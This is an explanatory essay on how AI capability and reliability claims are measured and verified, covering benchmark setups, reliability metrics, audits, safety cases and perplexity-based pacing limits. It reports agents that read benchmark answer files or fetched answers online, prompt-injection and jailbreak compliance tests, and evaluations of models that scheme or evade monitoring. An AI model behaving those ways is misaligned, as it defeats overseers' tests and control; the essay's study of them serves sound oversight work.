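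Scores also depend on which games are used. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's result as a victory over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol is from the public games, whereas the 30.2% for Opus 5 on ARC Prize's list is from the semi-private games. In the standard setup, Sol scored about 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held in OpenAI's setup, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5.

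### What 100% and 70.3% can support

OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the two sides also disagreed over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

They were mostly answering different questions, and ARC Prize has since accepted this. It may now report two results for a model, each labeled with its setup. The standard setup lets a model carry forward any notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses the memory features that the model's maker designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of results for GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2.

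| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, used the best result from each setup, but those results came from different levels of effort. With both setups at high effort, the gap was 45 points. The adapted setup also cost less, at about $19,000 for its best run compared with $26,000 for the other setup.

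The 100% score is more relevant for a customer who will use GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's own memory features, because it comes from a setup close to the product. The 70.3% score is better for comparing the model with a rival under the same restrictions. Even then, the restrictions may affect the two models differently, because a model trained to rely on stored reasoning loses more when the setup deletes that reasoning.

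Comparisons with people also depend on the setup. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who had no scratch pad and could not write programs. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote its own maze solvers and game simulators. ARC Prize attributes the performance in that setup to the model and its tools together.

Neither number measures reliability. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed mechanics and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. An insurance company couldn't tell from even a perfect score how often the model would mishandle a claim.

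A summary can also omit the setup labels given in the full report. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without the setup. GPT-5.6 has 7.78% in July, which matches the standard setup, and GPT-6 has 99.95% in September, which matches the adapted one. In the standard setup alone, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is a very large improvement in two months, but about 37 points of the apparent gain came from the change of setup.

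Vendors can use these score differences to promote their products. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* promotes a toolkit for building agents by comparing Claude Opus 5's score with the toolkit, 99.95%, to its official score, 30.16%. A good setup can evidently get much better results from a model, but a buyer would need to see the same toolkit tested on other work before concluding that it improves performance generally.

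### Twelve measures of reliability

Even with a fixed setup, an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton team whose four-part division of reliability appeared earlier, proposed twelve measures of this and other kinds of unreliability.

| Part of reliability | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, and use of time and money across repeated runs |
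| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success, measured in three ways |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly |

Outcome consistency applies to one task at a time and is then averaged over all tasks. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, then

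outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds gets 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time gets 0.

The team's February 2026 preprint used a different formula, which contained a mistake. It divided the variation between runs by the largest variation possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. But its estimate of the variation was always too high by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With four successes in five runs, the result was 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which the program replaced with 0. Every task without a unanimous result therefore scored 0. With the corrected formula, four out of five gives 0.36. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* credits four outside readers with spotting the error, which they could do because the formula was public.

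Robustness to rewording is a simple ratio:

prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded instructions / normal accuracy

with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when a customer writes "please end my plan" instead of "I want to cancel my subscription" scores 0.9.

For predictability, the team asks the agent how confident it is after each task. If the agent's confidence is c, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the main measure is

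predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

One measure penalises an agent much more for being 95% sure of a wrong answer than for being 55% sure. The other two assess calibration (whether the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where its confidence is 80%) and discrimination (whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails).

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would otherwise get an excellent score.

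### Two agents that average 80%

Suppose two agents each run every task in a test five times, and both succeed in 80% of runs. Agent A always fails the same fifth of the tasks. Agent B has an independent 80% chance of success on every run.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks with five successes out of five | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks with at least one success | 80% | 99.97% |
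| Average outcome consistency | 1 | About 0.49 |

The 33% is 0.8^5, and the 99.97% is 1 − 0.2^5.

Agent A is the better choice for unsupervised work if its owner knows which tasks not to give it. Agent B is better when answers can be checked quickly. For example, a programmer with a good automatic test can rerun Agent B until the code passes, and will almost always get a working program within five attempts. Retrying doesn't help with a refund that can't be reversed, because it has to be right on the first attempt.

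### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and reading files. τ-bench, the customer-service test, has 50 airline tasks, but the team kept only the 26 that an earlier audit had found free of errors.

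Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats. For models that allowed it, the team turned off deliberate randomness in the output, so the remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding and the load on the servers.

Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, while overall reliability improved a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did so only on some attempts. They handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to changes in wording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

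The tracker now covers 15 agents, including ones based on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton University, the new models are much more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The most accurate agent, with 80% accuracy, ranks third for reliability. These models are older than GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so the pattern may not hold for models from late 2026.

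The update also shows how easily a setup can corrupt a score. Some agents could open a file that contained the correct answers to GAIA. Others could tell from a folder name which benchmark they were taking, or went to a website that hosted the answers. Missing software made the agents fail every task with an Excel file. The team fixed these problems, but anyone comparing old and new results has to allow for the fixes as well as the newer models.

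### Objections to the Princeton scores

The team wanted to separate reliability from capability, but the separation is incomplete. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. An agent can also score well on outcome consistency by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time, yet its outcome consistency is 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15.

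The outcome score also depends on the number of runs. Agent B's average would be about 0.49 with five runs but 0.37 with a hundred, even though the agent is the same. Scores can therefore be compared only if everyone uses the same number of runs or corrects for the difference.

A more serious objection is that reliability rises more slowly than accuracy partly because of the scale. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and the agents already score between 0.84 and 0.99 on it. Raising even the lowest robustness score to 1 would add only about 0.05 to that agent's overall reliability. Accuracy starts much lower, so it has more room to rise.

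An agent also scores lower on two of the twelve measures if it varies its actions, even when it always reaches the right answer. Rabanser and colleagues reply that a company may need to audit how an agent reached its result, but they acknowledge that this matters less in open-ended work. Such a measure would probably be useful to a bank but not to a novelist using an AI assistant.

The sample is also small. With 26 τ-bench tasks, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 80% is about 15 points for an agent like A, because repeating a task it always passes adds no information. Even if the 130 attempts in five runs were independent and none involved a serious safety violation, the upper bound on the rate of such violations would still be about 2.3%.

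These objections weaken the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy by a measurable amount. They don't affect the simpler finding that an agent often passes a task on one run and fails it on another under the same conditions, which anyone can confirm by repeating the task.

### A noisy score or the wrong measurement

More runs reduce noise, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline tasks, presumably because the right response to some requests was to leave the booking alone.

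Such an agent would score 38% in every run, so a thousand runs would give a very precise number. It would also do well on most of the Princeton measures, because its outcomes would never vary, rewording the instructions would make no difference, and it could hardly break a rule against unauthorised changes. Only its accuracy would show how poor it was, and even then a buyer who saw 38% without knowing about the flaw might think the agent had some skill.

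Simulated customers cause a similar error. Many benchmarks use a language model to play the customer because hiring people for thousands of conversations is expensive. Caban reports a study that compared these simulations with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Switching simulated customers changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Agents also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, a difference that a test with only one kind of customer would miss.

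Somebody then has to grade the results, and simple agreement between two graders can mislead. If 95% of an agent's answers are correct, a program that marks everything correct will agree with a careful human 95% of the time. Researchers therefore use statistics such as kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In one comparison that Caban cites, two people had a kappa of 0.835. Against them, a program that searched for expected words reached only 0.049, and a single language model reached 0.567, higher than the 0.432 reached by a panel of three language models.

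Graders may agree perfectly about how the agent handled a conversation, producing a high kappa, and still learn little about how it handles real customers if the conversation was unrealistic.

Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. This finding is well supported, because three AI models coded the same papers and largely agreed. The broader claim, that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable or incomplete statistic, or none, is less well supported. The four coders' estimates ranged from 61% to 84%, and Caban had picked the papers partly to illustrate different mistakes. About a tenth of the quotations that the AI models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

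Caban also proposes, as a rule of thumb, multiplying the validity of the three stages. If the tasks are 70% valid, the simulated customers 80% and the grading 75%, the whole test is at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% valid. Errors at different stages can add up, but the product has no clear meaning, because the three inputs are different kinds of statistic and two errors can partly cancel out, as when an easy simulated customer makes up for a harsh grader. The separate figures are more useful, because a developer can use them to see which part of the test to repair.

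### Tests by governments

Governments now run their own comparisons. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American models did better than DeepSeek's, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity.

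In security tests, CAISI reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Those gaps are too large to be noise, but they depend on the attacks that CAISI chose. When one jailbreak fails against a model, a similar one may still work, so the 8% is not a general failure rate for American safeguards. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the findings as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests that use public benchmarks, though outsiders can't repeat those that use private ones.

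CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the company Moonshot, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the best American ones. Newer versions have since replaced all of these models, so the results are weak evidence of what either country's companies offer now.

Members of the international network of government AI institutes have tested the same models together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes began with Meta's Llama 3.1 in November 2024. In a later exercise, members tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts, and had both people and a language model grade the answers. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, but the AI grader's reliability also varied. A poor score in one language could therefore mean weak safeguards, a clumsy translation or bad grading. A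 third exercise, on agents, focused on problems with the test methods instead of ranking the models.

Members can run identical copies of a downloadable model, so any difference between their scores must come from the setup, the grading or chance. To find the cause, they can swap one part at a time, first the prompts and then the grader.

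## What a common standard of evidence would need

Unlike the government institutes, few people who argue about an AI system have agreed on how to test it. To see what such an agreement would have to contain, suppose a supplier tells a bank that its AI agent sends fewer than one in 1,000 payments to the wrong account. This claim is more precise than most claims about AI, but the bank and the supplier could still read the same test results in opposite ways.

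### One claim, eight requirements

The supplier and the customer first have to agree on what counts as a wrong account and what to divide the number of errors by. If a fraudster emails a forged invoice and the agent pays it, the agent has followed its instructions but paid a thief. The supplier would probably leave that case out, and the customer would count it. The denominator also affects the error rate. Suppose the agent receives 10,000 requests, hands 2,000 difficult ones to a person and makes the other 8,000 payments itself, sending 9 to the wrong account. That is 0.9 errors per 1,000 requests, but 1.1 per 1,000 payments.

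The claim should also state the operating conditions. Suppose the agent misdirects one in 10,000 payments to saved payees and one in 200 to new ones. A firm that sends 10% of its payments to new payees would average 0.59 errors per 1,000 payments, while one that sends 30% to new payees would average 1.57. The same agent would therefore meet the claim at the first firm but not at the second. The supplier should state the share of payments that went to new payees, the share of forged invoices in the test, and whether a person approves large payments.

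The sample size has to depend on the claim. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials with no failures, or about 7,750 with three. The supplier has to choose between these plans before the test. A supplier that plans for 2,995 trials and then sees three failures has shown only that the rate is below about 2.6 per 1,000. The longer test costs more, but a good agent is more likely to pass it.

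| True rate of wrong payments | Chance of passing: 2,995 trials, no failures | Chance of passing: about 7,750 trials, at most three failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 99% |

Repeated payments to the same supplier add little evidence if an agent that misreads a supplier's name does so every time. In that case, ten correct payments to each of 300 suppliers support only the claim that the agent's error rate is below 1%.

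A common standard needs to set scoring rules in advance, including rules for awkward cases. If the agent freezes in 40 trials and the supplier reruns them without reporting it, some failures may go uncounted. The standard also needs to account for the grader's mistakes. If a grader misses one wrong payment in five, a test with no recorded failures needs 3,744 trials to support the same claim.

Someone has to keep logs for as long as a failure can take to surface. A firm may complain after two months that its money never arrived. If the bank deleted the log after 30 days, nobody can tell whether the AI agent or a clerk chose the account. Missing records are also why nobody can now reconstruct what most Patriot missiles hit. A useful log records the version of the model, its instructions, the documents it read, the account it chose and any human correction. These logs contain bank details,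 so the bank also needs rules about who may read them.

The scorer should have no stake in the result, which rules out the supplier and its rivals. The scorer also needs enough access to do the work and the right to publish a bad result. Sellers of legal research tools could prevent a bad result from being published by withdrawing from a benchmark.

After the launch, the bank should report the number of mistakes together with the number of payments. At 100,000 payments a month, an agent at the limit would make about 100 mistakes, and would make 118 or more by chance in fewer than 5% of months. A count of 118 is therefore a reasonable trigger for an investigation, provided the bank hears about the mistakes. If customers report only half of them, an agent that makes 200 a month would appear to make only 100.

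Finally, the parties need a procedure that names an adjudicator for disputes, specifies which changes to the agent require a new test, and requires the supplier to register every attempt. Without the registration rule, a supplier could test 20 versions that are each exactly at the limit. There would be a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the supplier could then advertise that one.

Even with all of this in place, the parties could still dispute:

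- whether one wrong payment in 1,000 is good enough, and how often human clerks make the same mistake;
- whether a misdirected payment of £1 million should count the same as one of £10;
- whether the test still resembles real work once fraudsters have learned how the agent reads invoices;
- whether 95% confidence is enough for a bank that makes millions of payments;
- who bears the loss.

More trials would help with the third of these, and with part of the first if someone also tested clerks. The rest are choices about risk and money, which the bank, its customers and its regulator have to make.

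### Who gets to look

An evaluator who can only send requests and read the answers could count wrong payments in a test. Logs would add evidence from real use. With access to the model's internal workings, the evaluator could also look for faults that no ordinary payment would trigger.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. Under AEF-1, evaluators should be able to ask the model open-ended questions and ideally inspect its internals. They also need enough computing power and time to explore, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the findings. AEF-1 doesn't require companies to grant access, and it applies only to evaluators who already have some.

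Adan and colleagues ask who controls the computers, data, money and model access behind an evaluation. They studied twelve African projects and three joint tests by the international network of government institutes. Evaluators who designed a study but didn't control these resources had partial independence at most. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led the testing. No document shows Kenya running a model, so it may not be able to repeat the test if it doubts the result, although the lack of a record doesn't prove this.

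The same problem could arise with the payment agent. An evaluator who runs tests on free credits from the supplier can lose those credits after publishing an unfavorable report, and may soften the report to avoid this. A neutral fund that pays for the computing would remove that pressure, though the supplier could still close the account.

Researchers who probe a model without permission also risk a ban or a legal threat. Some have called for a safe harbour, a promise by developers or a rule in law that protects people who test in good faith. A company's promise binds only that company, and it protects researchers from retaliation but doesn't give them access. Any safe harbour would also need to define good faith carefully. For example, a researcher who tricks a live payment agent into sending her a stranger's money has exposed a fault, but the stranger may reasonably call it theft.

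AI companies have recently tried something closer to a resident inspector. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that outsiders have often seen only the final version of a model shortly before its release, when the company may already have used it internally for months. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't assess by testing the model alone.

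In September 2026 the leaders of several companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo wants these evaluators to try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report publicly. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the people controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

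These are significant concessions, and no law required OpenAI to make them. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definite conclusion.

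OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Every evaluator should insist on this right, because without it the public can't tell whether an evaluator found nothing or wasn't allowed to look. But the agreements bind only one company, for a few weeks or months.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author states a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. British law has long required safety cases for offshore oil platforms, but they are mostly voluntary for AI.

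For the payment agent, the main claim might be that fewer than one payment in 10,000 ends up in the wrong account. The supporting claims could be that the agent chooses the wrong account in fewer than one in 1,000 payments, and that a separate check of the payee's name stops 90% of those mistakes, which leaves fewer than one in 10,000. A critic would ask whether the check is likely to miss the same cases the agent gets wrong. If most of the agent's mistakes involve companies with nearly identical names, the check might stop only half of them, and the result would be one in 2,000. The safety case doesn't settle that question, but it lets the critic see which assumption to test.

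Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies the idea to models that might secretly work against their developers. It says a developer must be able to make four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect any reasoning about subversion.

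Much of the argument depends on the fourth claim, because if the company can't detect such reasoning, clean internal logs are weak evidence for the third. No sample can support the word "never" either. An outside evaluator could replace it with a bound, for example that fewer than one session in 10,000 contained an attempt, and estimate how many attempts the monitor would miss.

Safety cases lack a rule for when to reject them. A developer can write a long, careful document that persuades its own staff, as Boeing's assessment of MCAS did. Someone outside the company needs the authority to judge the argument inadequate and delay the launch.

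### The European code and the measurement standards

The European Commission released a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds companies either way, and signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Their developers must assess a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

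That covers independent scoring and field reports, two of the requirements above. But the code sets no failure rate for ordinary work, and its safety chapter doesn't list misdirected payments as a risk, so a bank couldn't use the code to check the supplier's claim.

The measurement standards apply to a much wider range of systems but have less force. NIST has a voluntary risk management framework, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that both are meant mainly for internal governance. A supplier could follow either one without publishing an error rate. The benchmark advice from NIST and the international network would help an evaluator write a protocol for the payment agent, but the supplier is free to ignore that advice.

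Kim and colleagues propose an outside review that borrows from accounting. An auditor checks a company's figures, while an assurance team also examines how the company produced them. Their reviewers interview everyone from managers to the people a system affects, and rate each stage of the work against a list of good practices. The researchers tested the review on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. The reviews found problems specific to each system, which is encouraging, but two trials can't show that a good rating predicts fewer failures. The researchers acknowledge that they assume a link between process and results without testing it. Aviation regulators make the same assumption about software, though they have decades of safe flights to support it.

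### Testing a secret system

An army won't publish the weaknesses of its targeting software, and a bank may not want fraudsters to study its payment agent. Evaluators could still test such systems in three ways, which work better together.

The army could let in evaluators with security clearances, who would see everything and publish only a verdict. This is the simplest method, and it works even for questions that nobody thought of beforehand. But outsiders would have to trust evaluators they can't check. Few experts have the right clearance, many of them have worked for the armed forces, and the government can withdraw the clearance of an evaluator it dislikes. It would help if evaluators had a right like Apollo's to say publicly what they were not allowed to see, even when their findings are secret.

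Evaluators could also keep the test secret. They would write the questions and answers, then publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. After the test, they could show the file to an agreed judge, who would confirm that nobody had changed the answers to suit the result. But the evaluators have to give the model the questions, and if it runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record them, so each set is safe to use only once. To avoid this, the developer would have to hand over the model to run on the evaluators' computers.

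Secret questions are also harder to correct. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, contain errors. Researchers could look for those errors because the questions are public. If a hidden answer key for 3,000 payments were wrong 6.5% of the time, a perfect agent would appear to fail 195 times. An answer key's error rate has to be far lower than the error rate claimed for the agent, and outsiders can't check whether a sealed key meets that standard.

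The third method is cryptographic proof of which model ran. A developer can publish a fingerprint of the model's numerical weights. Special hardware can then sign a statement that a model with that fingerprint produced a given answer. A zero-knowledge proof can do something similar using mathematics alone, without revealing the weights. The hardware method requires trusting the chip's maker, and for large models the mathematical method takes far more computing than running the model.

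With signed logs, a bank's auditor could check that the supplier had not swapped the tested agent for a cheaper one. If a different model handled 1% of payments, a random sample of 299 signed logs would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The fingerprint has to cover the agent's instructions and tools as well as the model, since the same model can behave very differently when these change. Even perfect proof that the agent is the one tested would not show that the test was good.

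If rival states tested their weapons on one agreed set of scenarios, following the example of the joint nuclear tests of 1988, these methods would help them trust one another's scores. The states would still have to agree on the correct answers for each scenario.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November and December 2026, scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed a shared measure of AI capability. They ran into many of the same difficulties that arise in measuring reliability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed comparing models by perplexity. He suggested that companies adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*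 that, a week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

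loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons why it makes a poor limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out those reasons.

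One is that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on a combined capability score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

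Kaplan also warned that a company can very easily make its loss look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be very capable. A subtler change would be harder to spot. Suppose engineers divide the model's probabilities for the tokens that make up 1% of the text by 22,000. The loss on each of those tokens rises by about 10 (ln 22,000), so the average loss rises by about 0.1. For comparison, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99. The engineers could undo the change after the measurement.

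His last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing companies is also difficult, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with log probabilities that add up to −100 for each. If one divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the models would also have to be tested on the same text, and OpenAI measured its loss on its own internal source code. Larsen and colleagues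 think a third party could easily assemble a shared dataset.

Kaplan rightly criticizes a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", and he acknowledged in his essay that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies. Kaplan suggests adding three measures: what the model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two positions are fairly close. Neither company has said who would check the numbers. Larsen and colleagues note that the proposal names no adjudicator, but they would still support it if a reasonable third party enforced it.

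The danger of gaming grew because a limit on loss gives a company a reason to make its own loss look worse. It had no such reason when a low loss was simply a sign of good research.

### Gaming, outdated tests, cost and secrets

People will game any test that matters to them, but gaming is less worthwhile if they also publish a second number that gets worse when they game the first. The payment agent's supplier could reduce the agent's errors by handing every difficult payment to a person, but this would be less attractive if it also had to publish the share of payments it handed over. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and try to recover abilities that a company has hidden. That would catch crude tricks, though they admit it may sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming.

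A good definition of failure also helps. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) wanted a rule for which computing work a slowdown should restrict. They asked that the rule hold up when companies relabel their activities, and that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply it. The bank could test its definition of failure against the second condition by having several experts apply it to the same 100 logged payments. If they disagree about ten of them, the definition is too imprecise to support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000.

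A common standard can also keep a bad measure in use. MMLU was useful when GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, but by 2025 GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, close to the ceiling set by the test's faulty questions. Companies then stopped reporting it. They were probably right to, but the decision was theirs alone, and a company could drop a test for worse reasons. A standard could give each test an expiry date and require the old and new versions to overlap for a while, so that readers can compare results across the change. A failure rate also stays useful longer than an exam score, because a tester can demand one failure in 10,000 once one in 1,000 becomes easy.

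Large firms can afford more testing than small ones, and a badly designed rule would protect the large firms. For software, though, the trials themselves are often cheap. Checking 7,750 test payments at two minutes each would take one person about 260 hours, which a start-up selling to banks can probably manage. Lawyers, specialist auditors and custom test sets are likely to cost more. A public body could provide shared test sets and let firms with few customers begin with a weaker claim and a smaller sample. Kim and colleagues argue that many organisations can't design their own review, so a standard one would help them. Evaluators also face costs, and an evaluator in Nairobi may need funding more than a software company in London does.

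Most of what a reader needs can be published without revealing harmful secrets: the definition, the conditions, the number of trials and the number of failures. OpenAI published its figures even though Pachocki admitted that they give competitors a clearer view of its progress. Publication is harder when the conditions of failure are themselves secret, such as the kind of camouflage that fools a weapon. The army could give that detail to cleared evaluators and legislators and publish only the overall failure rate. The public would then know how often the weapon fails, but not whether it fails in the kind of place where they live.
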